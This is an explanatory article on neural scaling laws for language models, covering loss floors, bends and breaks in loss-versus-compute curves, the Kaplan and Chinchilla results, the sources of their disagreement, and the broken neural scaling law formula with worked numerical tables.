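# Do neural network loss curves bend, break or level off at large scale?

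## How loss is plotted against compute, and what a floor, a bend and a break are

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. The best-studied case is the large language model, a network that learns to predict text. As developers use more computing in training, the prediction error falls, and on logarithmic axes the results of small and large models lie close to a straight line. Developers rely on this regularity when they train a series of cheap models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to judge whether a model that costs a thousand times more is worth building.

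The points lie close to a line but not exactly on one. Over a wide enough range of compute budgets, the curve tends to flatten. This might mean that further progress is getting harder, or it might only reflect the choice of axes, in which case it is not evidence about how the next model will perform. Telling the two apart takes a few definitions and some school algebra.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

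A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a 100% chance scores 0, and one that gave it a 5% chance scores about 3.0. The loss in a scaling law is the average of these losses over a large body of text that the model did not see in training, measured in nats per token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

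Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues warn in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the constants in their formulas "depend on the vocabulary size and tokenization" and have no fundamental meaning.

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens it trains on. C is the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Kaplan and colleagues estimate that C is roughly 6ND. For each token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion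 tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

### The frontier and the ladder

A developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The losses at each budget formed a valley when plotted against model size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too few tokens.

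The bottom of each valley is the lowest loss for that compute budget, and the curve through all the bottoms is the compute-optimal frontier. In practice, researchers approximate the frontier by fitting a curve to the best run they have at each compute level, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026). The loss of a single model size always levels off as tokens accumulate, but that plateau reflects the limits of that one model. Only the frontier shows how much compute it takes to reach a given loss when everything else is chosen well.

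A scaling ladder is a series of models, called rungs, that share one recipe and increase in size and compute budget. *ArchSpace* (2026) contains a small one. Its best run at 10^18 FLOPs trained a model with 93 million parameters on 1.48 billion tokens and reached a loss of 3.4743, averaged over eleven kinds of text. The best run at 10^20 FLOPs trained a model with 1.21 billion parameters on 12 billion tokens and reached 2.7127. Researchers fit a curve to the rungs and extend it to larger budgets. If they have the budget, they then train a larger model that they left out of the fit (a held-out run) and check whether the curve predicted its loss.

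### Why a power law is straight

A power law has the form L = kC^(-γ), with k and γ constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log k - γ log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope -γ. Put differently, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(-γ), and on logarithmic axes equal factors are equal distances. With γ = 0.05, each tenfold increase takes about 11% off the loss. The reverse also holds. As Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show by integration, a slope that stays constant over some range on these axes implies a power law over that range.

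A pure power law approaches zero as compute grows, but the loss on real text cannot. For a sequence of fair coin flips, the best possible predictor, however large, gives each outcome a probability of one half and has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, per flip. Text is more predictable than coin flips, but many sentences could continue in several ways, and no amount of training can determine which one the writer chose.

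*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) splits the loss, L, into two parts. The irreducible loss, or floor, written E here, estimates the entropy of the data, which is its inherent unpredictability. The reducible loss, L - E, estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they match exactly.

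Interpreting E as the entropy of the text assumes, as Henighan and colleagues state, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the text perfectly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) adds that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true random process generates it. In practice, E is the constant that makes the curve fit best, and different fits to the same runs can give different values.

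### The standard formula and its frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. Their fit to more than 400 runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's own size and token count, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, most of which is the floor, E. The formula is still widely used, and *Skaling* (2026) lists it as one of the two most common.

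To get the frontier, fix C and ask which N is best. Since D = C/(6N), a larger model means fewer tokens. Increasing N by 1% lowers the parameter penalty by about α% of itself and raises the token penalty by about β% of itself. At the best N the two changes cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

So on the frontier the two penalties keep a fixed ratio to each other. Replacing D with C/(6N) in this equation shows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and D then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Put either result back into its penalty term and the same power of C comes out both times. The frontier is therefore

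L(C) = E + kC^(-γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This is a power law plus a floor. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, γ is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. It is smaller than either exponent because the compute budget has to be shared between parameters and tokens. The constant k is about 1,070 when C is in FLOPs.

When γ is small, reducing the loss takes a lot more compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute, or about 90 times, and halving it twice takes about 8,000 times. These figures are sensitive to the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that α and β are both one third, which makes γ one sixth, so each halving takes 64 times the compute. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote the curve that Microsoft AI fitted to a recent ladder of models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its exponent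 is 0.177, so each halving takes about 50 times the compute.

### How a curve can bend while the law stays the same

Most people who look at a loss curve look at the raw loss, with the floor still in it. Its steepness at any one point, the local slope, follows from differentiating the frontier:

d(log L)/d(log C) = -γkC^(-γ)/L = -γ(L - E)/L

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the same kind of quantity under the name "effective slope", which is the exponent times the share of the loss that is still reducible. That share shrinks as the loss falls, so the curve flattens.

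With E = 1.69, a model at a loss of 3.0 has 1.31 nats of reducible loss, 44% of the total, and the slope is about -0.067. At a loss of 2.0, only 0.31 nats are reducible, and the slope is about -0.024. E, k and γ are the same at both points, even though the change in slope looks like a slowdown of almost two thirds on a plot. In both cases, ten times more compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, which lowers the total loss from 3.0 to about 2.61 and from 2.0 to about 1.91.

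The table follows the frontier further, using the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Raw loss | Reducible loss | Compute on the frontier (FLOPs) | Local slope | Compute multiple for a further 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.31 | 9 × 10^18 | -0.067 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.81 | 2 × 10^20 | -0.050 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 1 × 10^23 | -0.024 | 13 |
| 1.8 | 0.11 | 9 × 10^25 | -0.009 | about 6 million |

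The last row should not be taken as a forecast, since it depends almost entirely on whether the floor is really at 1.69.

The ladder in *ArchSpace* shows the same thing in real measurements. The raw loss bends visibly, falling with a slope of about -0.059 between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs and about -0.049 over the next factor of ten. A single power law with an exponent of 0.135 above a floor of 1.83 reproduces all five measured losses to within 0.01 nats, so the flattening needs no further explanation. However, five points are too few to establish that floor.

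Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that a correct plot of raw loss should be curved, and that fitting a straight line to it can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is one paper that still fits a straight line to raw loss, with no floor. This causes little error over a narrow range of budgets, because the slope barely changes, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating far.

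### Bend, break and saturation

A bend is any change in a curve's local slope, whatever the cause. A bend alone does not show how much more compute the next improvement will take, partly because improvement can be measured in two ways. Along any power law, with or without a floor, each further reduction of a fixed amount, say 0.1 nats, requires multiplying compute by a larger factor. Cutting the reducible loss by a fixed fraction requires multiplying compute by the same factor each time, as long as the exponent stays constant. The second measure is the relevant one for judging whether progress is taking more compute than the trend implied.

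A break is a transition between two stretches of the curve that follow power laws with different exponents, so it changes how much compute is needed to halve the reducible loss. If γ dropped from 0.154 to 0.10, halving the reducible loss would take about 1,000 times as much compute instead of about 90 times, and every forecast made from the earlier stretch would be too optimistic. A break can also raise γ. If it rose to 0.20, the same halving would take 32 times as much compute.

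Saturation is when the loss curve flattens because the loss is nearing its floor, E. The exponent can stay the same, but there is little left to gain, and no amount of compute can take the loss below E. The last few hundredths of a nat may still matter. Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept getting better at classifying pictures, after some extra training for that task, even at sizes where their raw loss had already bent towards the floor. They suggest that the last few bits may carry a lot of meaning, though their evidence for this comes from images, not text.

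The three are hard to tell apart on raw-loss axes. An unbroken power law above a floor starts out nearly straight and gradually levels off towards a horizontal line at height E. Saturation is the far end of this curve, where it is almost flat. A break to a smaller exponent also makes the curve shallower, and if the transition is gradual, it is impossible to distinguish by eye from the flattening caused by the floor. A break to a larger exponent is easier to spot, since a floor never makes a curve steeper.

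Plotting L - E, the loss minus its floor, distinguishes a curve that is flattening toward the floor from one that breaks. The unbroken law becomes a straight line, including the part that looked saturated. A break still appears as an elbow between two straight stretches, because a change of regime changes the slope (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Near the floor, however, L - E is tiny, so small measurement errors look large on the logarithmic scale.

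The other drawback is that the researcher has to supply a value for E. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a common procedure in which researchers estimate the floor from one ladder, then fit straight lines to the logarithm of the reducible loss on the others. If the true floor is E but the researcher subtracts F, the slope on the new plot is -γ(L - E)/(L - F), which is constant only when F equals E. If the true floor is 1.69, subtracting 1.60 gives a slope of about -0.144 at a loss of 3.0 and -0.119 at 2.0, so the line seems to flatten. Subtracting 1.80 gives slopes of about -0.168 and -0.238 at the same losses, so the line seems to steepen. With only a few noisy runs, a researcher could mistake either change for a break.

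## Kaplan's straight line in 2020 and Chinchilla's bent one in 2022

Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against compute in 2020 without subtracting a loss floor. If text has a floor well above zero, their curve should have flattened as compute grew, but they reported a straight line over eight orders of magnitude. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained larger models and got a curve that visibly bends. Both groups used the same kind of network, so the obvious possible explanations are differences in the range of compute budgets, how each group counted compute, and how well each group trained its smallest models.

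### A line without a floor

The 2020 models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. At each compute level the researchers took the lowest loss that any model size had reached, and they fitted

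L(C) = (K/C)^0.050, with K = 3.1 × 10^8 PF-days

One PF-day (petaflop/s-day) is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The formula gives a loss of 4.7 nats at 10^-5 PF-days and 2.7 nats at 1 PF-day.

The compute in this formula is an adjusted figure. Most runs used a batch of 524,288 tokens per parameter update, which is wasteful for a small model, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch and plotted that instead. By their formula, the adjustment divides the compute of a run that ends at 4.7 nats by about 5, but that of a run that ends at 2.7 nats by only about 1.3. This shifts the small-model end of the curve left and makes the line shallower (the exponent was 0.057 before the adjustment). They also left one-layer networks out of the fit, because the step from one layer to two makes a noticeable lump in the curve.

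Kaplan and his colleagues had some reasons to accept a line with no floor. Power laws fitted their results much better than logarithmic curves, and they saw no deviation from the power laws at the upper end. They also derived the compute exponent a second way, from the shape of individual training runs, and got 0.054. This second estimate is weaker support than it looks, because the formula for the training runs also had no floor.

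Kaplan et al. never argued that the loss could go to zero. They wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language has non-zero entropy, but they judged that the lowest possible loss was far below anything they had reached. A floor near 1.7 nats should still have visibly bent the curve within their range. As the loss fell from 4.7 to 2.7 nats, its reducible share would have dropped from 64% to 37%, making the local slope about 40% shallower. The 1.7 figure comes from Chinchilla, which used different text and a different tokenizer, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that something was straightening the curve.

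### The compute trend against the data trend

The 2020 paper also contains an argument that its own line has to fail. Besides the compute law, Kaplan and colleagues had a data law, which gives the lowest loss a large model can reach on D tokens before it begins to memorise them at the expense of new text:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

They got this by training one model on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes, and stopping each run when the test loss stopped falling.

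Their recipe for spending compute put most of any increase into model size. Ten times more compute meant about five times more parameters but only about twice as many tokens, with the number of tokens, D, growing as C^0.26. Under the data law, the lowest loss the data allows therefore falls only as about C^(-0.025), which they round to C^(-0.03). The loss predicted by the compute law starts above this limit but falls faster, as C^(-0.050), so the two eventually cross. Past that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows.

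Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two lines cross at about 10^4 PF-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, with roughly 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. With the rounded constants printed in the paper, the crossing is near 10^5 PF-days and 1.5 nats, because the lines are nearly parallel and small changes in their exponents move the intersection a long way.

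Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this point might mark where models have extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token, or about 0.57 bits per character at WebText2's 4.3 characters per token. To guess how the levelling-off would look, they considered appending random tokens to every passage, which would raise all losses by a constant. The distance from that noise floor would then be the better measure, since even a small decrease in it might mean a large improvement in quality.

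Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues found a similar conflict in models of 8×8-pixel images, and suggested what might happen at the crossing. Larger models learn faster per token, but only up to a limit given by the data law, L(D). Near the crossing, the compute frontier would bend and then follow L(D), though they were not certain of this. This would be a break, with the slope changing from -0.05 to about -0.03. On such curves, cutting the total loss by a tenth takes 8 times the compute before the break and over 30 times after it.

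Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained before Chinchilla, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, about two thirds of the predicted crossing budget, and Chinchilla took about the same. Developers have since gone past that budget. Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, as Czech, Xu and colleagues note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). This is 44 times the crossing budget and beyond the upper end of the tenfold uncertainty.

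This does not refute the argument, which only applies to developers who follow the 2020 recipe. For Chinchilla's compute budget, that recipe calls for fewer than 400 billion tokens, while DeepMind used 1.4 trillion. If the number of tokens D grows as C^0.5, where C is compute, the loss that the data allow falls as C^(-0.0475). That is almost as fast as the compute law, so the crossing moves beyond any conceivable budget. The predicted breakdown therefore came mostly from training large models on too little data. The 2020 line must still fail eventually, because loss on text has a minimum above zero and the line, if extended, reaches 1 nat at 2.7 × 10^28 FLOPs.

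The 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted probably matches the 1.7 conjecture only by coincidence. The 2020 tokenizer had a vocabulary of 50,257 while Chinchilla's had about 32,000, and the texts differed too.

### Three slopes on one frontier

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. The researchers say they used larger models partly because they had noticed slight curvature in the frontier.

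The Chinchilla team trained each model size four times, with the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) decaying over four different lengths of training. They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. In an appendix, they fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of these points. The three lines don't match, so a projection from very small models differs from one based on larger models.

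Their fitted formula gives a rough estimate of how large the disagreement should be. The table splits the range of their nine fixed budgets, 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and extends a straight line from each part to Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

| Stretch of the frontier (FLOPs) | Average slope | Loss predicted at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
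| 6 × 10^18 to 4.8 × 10^19 | -0.064 | 1.49 |
| 4.8 × 10^19 to 3.8 × 10^20 | -0.052 | 1.66 |
| 3.8 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | -0.042 | 1.79 |
| The formula with its floor | | 1.93 |

Every straight line predicts too low a loss, and the first two end up below the floor of 1.69. A developer who extrapolated from the lowest-compute third would have expected a loss 0.44 nats lower than the formula gives.

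The table shows only that a floor is enough to produce a bend of this kind. It doesn't establish that the measured bend has exactly this size, because the formula has the floor built in. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their formula fits runs at or below 10^21 FLOPs less well than larger ones. They fitted it with a Huber loss, which gives less weight to outliers, and this treated the small runs as outliers. When they gave large errors more weight, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

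So one set of constants did not fit the small and large runs equally well. Either a single power law above a floor is slightly the wrong shape, or something specific to the small runs skewed their results. The fitted constants also have more decimal places than their certainty justifies, and a later refit of the same runs gave a floor of about 1.82.

### The other curvature

Hoffmann and colleagues report curvature in their appendix, but write that "we do not take this in to account" and leave it for future work. This curvature is in the curve that gives the best model size for each compute budget. It is separate from the bend in the loss, which their formula includes because it has a floor. In all three of their analyses, they assumed that the best model size follows a power law in compute, but at high budgets it seemed to fall below the power law. If so, large models should be even smaller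 than they recommended.

The two curvatures need different explanations. The floor E bends the loss curve, but it leaves the size curve straight because it adds the same amount to every model's loss and so doesn't affect which size is best at a given budget. If the size curve really is concave, either one of the two penalty terms must depart from its power law or the measurements must be drifting.

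Drift is quite possible, because the best size is hard to measure when loss changes so little around it. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model anywhere between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. At a slope of -0.05, 20% more compute lowers the loss by less than 1%. A researcher can therefore misjudge the best size by a factor of two and still plot the loss frontier almost correctly.

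The usual way to find the bottom of a valley is to fit a parabola to it. Czech and colleagues tried this on artificial, noise-free losses generated from Chinchilla's formula. The parabola put the bottom in the wrong place even without noise, because the valley is lopsided when α and β differ. With models from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the fitted line for the best token count had the right exponent but was off by about 4% in height. An error that is the same at every budget shifts the size curve without bending it. In real data published for Llama 3, most of the error went away once Czech and colleagues removed the budgets where the tested sizes sat off to one side of the valley or where the valley was too flat to fit.

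The loss curve bends if the chosen model size moves further from the optimum as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes Hoffmann's formula is correct and compares a developer who divides compute optimally between model size and training tokens with one who follows the 2020 recipe. The first developer's reducible loss follows a perfect power law. The second adds tokens too slowly. Because tokens (D) grow with compute (C) only as C^0.27, the token penalty falls with an exponent of 0.28 × 0.27, or about 0.076, which is about half the 0.154 on the true frontier. As the model-size penalty shrinks, the token penalty comes to dominate and the curve gets shallower. This looks like a break on a plot, but a better division of the same compute would remove it.

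### The uncounted output layer

The 2020 line is straight for at least one identifiable reason. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of the parameter count because models of different depths then fell on a single trend, and they left the same parameters out of the compute count. But a language model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, accounts for most of the computation in a small model.

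Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, report the size of the error for their own models. Their smallest model has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, so the 2020 method understates its compute by a factor of about 16. For their largest, with 901 million parameters, the factor is 1.09.

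On a plot, this moves the small models far to the left and leaves the large ones almost where they were. A curve with a floor is steepest at the left, so stretching that end sideways brings its slope closer to that of the rest and makes the curve look straighter.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested whether this could turn a curve with a known floor into a straight line. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion to match the 2020 range. They then left the embedding parameters out of the compute count and fitted a power law with no floor. The line fitted well, with an exponent of 0.066, or 0.069 with the constants from the later refit. The 2020 exponent before the batch-size adjustment was 0.057.

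A researcher who counts compute this way, at this scale, can therefore miss a floor that is certainly there. It is less clear how much of the actual 2020 line this explains. The simulation applies Hoffmann's formula to models tens of thousands of times smaller than any used to fit it, and the exponent still comes out 16 to 21% too high. Pearce and Song trained some very small models, but to check how compute is divided between N and D, not to check the shape of the loss curve.

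### Warm-up, batch size and learning rate

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 set-up and corrected it one step at a time. They used over 900 runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters and compute budgets that double from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. They mainly wanted to explain why the two papers' rules for dividing compute differ, but they also plotted the lowest loss at each budget after every correction.

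After counting the output layer, Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. In the 2020 set-up, the warm-up lasts 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At low compute budgets, the best run for a small model ends before the warm-up does. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up's length in tokens equal to the model's parameter count, about 5 million for the smallest model.

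They then tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a setting of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters). With 524,288 tokens in every batch, the best small models get only a few hundred updates. After a sweep of 642 runs, they chose batch sizes from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, with the learning rate falling from 0.013 to 0.0024.

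The shorter warm-up and the tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the lowest budgets but made little difference at the highest. Poor training therefore raises the left end of the curve and makes it steeper there, which exaggerates the bend. If the loss of well-trained models fell from 5 to 3 nats over this range of budgets, the average slope would be -0.067. If poor settings added 1 nat to the first point and nothing to the last, the average slope would become -0.091, with most of the extra steepness at the low-budget end.

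*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a simple model of why this happens, in which bad settings multiply the reducible loss by a factor that grows with their distance from the best settings and leave the floor unchanged. If that distance is the same at every scale, the factor is constant and the slope of the reducible loss does not change. If the best settings move as networks grow and the researcher's do not, the factor changes with network size, and so does the slope. Letting the best settings move with scale seemed to improve the model's extrapolations, but letting the sensitivity to them vary as well seemed to make the extrapolations worse.

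The 2020 set-up contained two errors with opposite effects on the small end of the curve. Leaving the output layer out of the compute count flattens it, while the long warm-up and large batch steepen it. Porian and colleagues found that these effects nearly cancel, which they say may be a coincidence. Their reproduction of the 2020 curve therefore almost matches their fully corrected curve, but correcting only the compute count would make the curve bend too much.

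It also complicates the account from Pearce and Song, who simulate small models that are as well trained as Hoffmann's formula implies, whereas the real 2020 models were not. The batch-size adjustment was meant to correct for part of this problem. Porian and colleagues attribute the difference between the straight line and the bent one partly to how compute was counted and partly to Hoffmann's larger budgets, where the loss is closer to its floor.

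### What the tuned curve predicts

Porian and colleagues fitted a saturating power law, which is a power law plus a floor, to each of their curves. Only the fit to the tuned runs extrapolated well. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of good settings. The tuned curve has an exponent of about 0.1, twice that of the 2020 line, which has no floor.

They tested the fit on a held-out run, a 901-million-parameter model trained on about 14 billion tokens with roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOPs. It reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the prediction. They also trained the model with 12 other combinations of batch size and learning rate, and none reached a lower loss, so poor settings did not distort the result at the largest scale.

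However, this extrapolation reaches only about three times the largest budget in the fit. With Hoffmann's constants, a curve with a floor and a straight line continuing the curve's final slope would differ by only about 0.01 nats at that point. That is larger than the measurement error of 0.002, but small enough to make it hard to tell one floor from another.

The tuned experiment also has a flaw that could add to the bend. Its runs kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, while most developers lower it towards the end of training. In a separate experiment, Porian and colleagues found that lowering it helps more as compute grows and appears to make the loss fall faster. In one of their checks, a 108-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.53 nats with the tuned settings and a constant learning rate, and 3.44 with a decaying learning rate and the older, untuned settings. Runs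 with both improvements would probably give a steeper curve at the upper end than the one they fitted, so the exponent of 0.1 may be too low.

### How much of the bend is the floor

Hoffmann's bend is the harder one to attribute to known errors. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the embeddings, the output layer and the attention layers, and their compute figures stay within about 10% of 6ND for the sizes they list. They matched the learning rate decay to the length of each run, and most of their models were large enough for the output layer and the warm-up to matter little. In their formula, the local slope flattens from -0.070 to -0.037 between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. None of the known errors is large enough at that scale to halve a slope, so most of the bend is probably the ordinary flattening as loss approaches a floor. Tuning could explain some of the rest, because they took batch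 sizes and other settings from existing rules of thumb instead of sweeping them at each size. That might also be why their formula fitted the runs that used the least compute worst.

Below about 10^19 FLOPs, by contrast, errors of half a nat or more are as large as the effects a researcher would want to measure. The loss curve from a series of training runs at increasing scale can therefore look straight or bent depending on which errors the researchers have corrected.

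This matters for large models because the small runs strongly influence the fitted floor. Suppose two curves both pass through 2.943 nats at 8 × 10^19 FLOPs with a local slope of -0.06. One has an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of 1.18, and the other has an exponent of 0.154 and a floor of 1.80.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with floor 1.18 | Loss with floor 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10^16 | 5.42 | 6.22 |
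| 2.6 × 10^19 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 8 × 10^19 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.66 | 1.95 |

The curves are almost identical for the largest models in the ladder but 0.8 nats apart for the smallest. That gap would be easy to measure if the small models were well trained, but a long warm-up and an oversized batch can together add about that much to their loss. A researcher with badly tuned small models could pick the curve with the higher floor when the lower one is right, and would then predict a loss 0.3 nats too high for a model on the scale of Llama 3 405B.

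Tuning at these budgets cannot reveal a change of exponent that begins at larger ones. The held-out run of Porian and colleagues used about 1/475,000 of the compute of Llama 3 405B. Hoffmann and colleagues got much closer to that scale with Chinchilla and Gopher, but they point out that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale and that they had no tests at intermediate scales.

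## Broken neural scaling laws: curves made of several power laws

On the compute-optimal frontier, Hoffmann's formula has the same exponent at every scale, so fitting it gives one exponent even if the measured curve has a break. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula that can represent breaks. It joins several power laws end to end, with smooth transitions between them. They took the idea from astrophysics, where researchers use such curves to model various physical phenomena.

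### The formula

With L for the loss and E for the floor, a curve with one break has the form

L(x) = E + b · x^(-c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f)

Each further break multiplies the second term by another bracket with its own c, d and f. The variable x is the quantity being scaled up, such as compute, parameters or training tokens. L can also be another performance measure, such as an error rate.

Without the bracket, the formula is the familiar power law plus a floor. The constant b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is the exponent of the first stretch. The three constants in the bracket describe the break:

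- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- c₁ is the change in the exponent, so the second stretch has exponent c₀ + c₁.
- f is the width of the transition. A small f gives a sharp elbow and a large f gives a gradual curve.

Far below the break, x/d is small and the bracket is very close to 1, so it has no effect. Far above the break, the 1 inside the bracket becomes negligible and the bracket turns into (x/d)^(-c₁), which is a second power law multiplied onto the first. In between, the exponent of the reducible loss is

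c₀ + c₁ · u/(1 + u), with u = (x/d)^(1/f)

Half of the change has happened by x = d. The middle 80% happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 3 for f = 0.25, 81 for f = 1 and more than 6,500 for f = 2.

A positive c₁ makes the curve steeper after the break, and a negative one makes it shallower. If c₀ + c₁ is below zero, the curve turns upward. The formula can therefore describe double descent, in which test results get worse as models or datasets grow, then improve again. Setting c₀ to zero gives a flat first stretch, which suits tasks where small models do no better than random guessing.

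### A break with numbers

Suppose the frontier follows Hoffmann's constants up to 10^24 FLOPs, where the exponent drops from 0.154 to 0.10. With compute measured in units of 10^20 FLOPs, the constants are E = 1.69, b = 0.91, c₀ = 0.154, d = 10,000 and c₁ = -0.054. Let f be 0.25, which makes the break fairly sharp.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Exponent at this point | Loss without the break | Loss with the break |
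|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.154 | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 10^22 | 0.154 | 2.138 | 2.138 |
| 10^24 | 0.127 | 1.910 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.798 | 1.829 |
| 10^28 | 0.100 | 1.743 | 1.778 |

Even at 100 times the compute where the break occurs, the loss is only 0.03 nats higher than it would have been without the break. But reaching a loss of 1.80 takes about 10^27 FLOPs with the break, 11 times the roughly 9 × 10^25 needed without it. A researcher therefore needs very precise measurements to detect a break that would change a developer's compute budget by a factor of ten.

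### The shared benchmark

A formula with more constants will nearly always fit the same points more closely, so a fair comparison needs points that the fit did not use. Caballero and colleagues used a benchmark from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022). One image model in that paper shows why close fit is a poor guide to prediction. Power laws plus a floor, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, fitted the model's smaller runs almost equally well. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fitted those runs best, but the curve with 0.40 predicted the later results best.

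Each curve in the benchmark shows a model's results as the number of training examples grows. Researchers fit a formula to the points in the lower half of the range and test it on the points in the upper half. The error measure is the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, so an error of 0.01 means predictions are off by about 1%.

Caballero and colleagues compared their broken law with a pure power law, a power law plus a floor, a power law with a flat start, and an S-shaped curve that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had designed. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of the 72 vision tasks, and the S-shaped curve came second with 14%. On the 20 language tasks, the broken law extrapolated best on 75%, and no other formula was best on more than 10%.

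These are clear wins, but over a short distance. The largest test point has only twice as many training examples as the largest point in the fit. Caballero and colleagues also show successful forecasts over longer distances, in one case to more than 100,000 times the compute. That case uses OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 and its smaller predecessors on a held-out collection of code. They plotted only their own formula for it, so the case does not show that the curve needed a break.

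### Downstream scores and pretraining loss

Most of the benchmark's curves measure not loss but performance on downstream tasks, which the model did not train on directly. All 72 vision curves show error rates on image classification tasks, for which a trained model gets only 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. Ten of the 20 language curves show scores on tasks such as unit conversion.

Downstream scores often stay near random guessing and then improve quickly, a shape that a power law plus a floor cannot follow. For one image model on ImageNet, a standard classification test, the power law plus a floor had an error of 12.7%, compared with 0.7% for the broken law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses the one-break formula to predict a model's accuracy on a downstream task from its loss.

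That leaves ten loss curves, five for translation and five for language modelling. The broken law had the lowest error on all five translation curves, but each of those tests has a single held-out point, so a very low error can be luck. The language-modelling results bear most directly on whether pretraining loss bends. The table gives errors as percentages of the loss, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

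| Model size (parameters) | Pure power law | Power law plus floor | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 0.64% | 0.030% | 0.043% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.146% | 0.090% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.092% | 0.079% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.074% | 0.059% |
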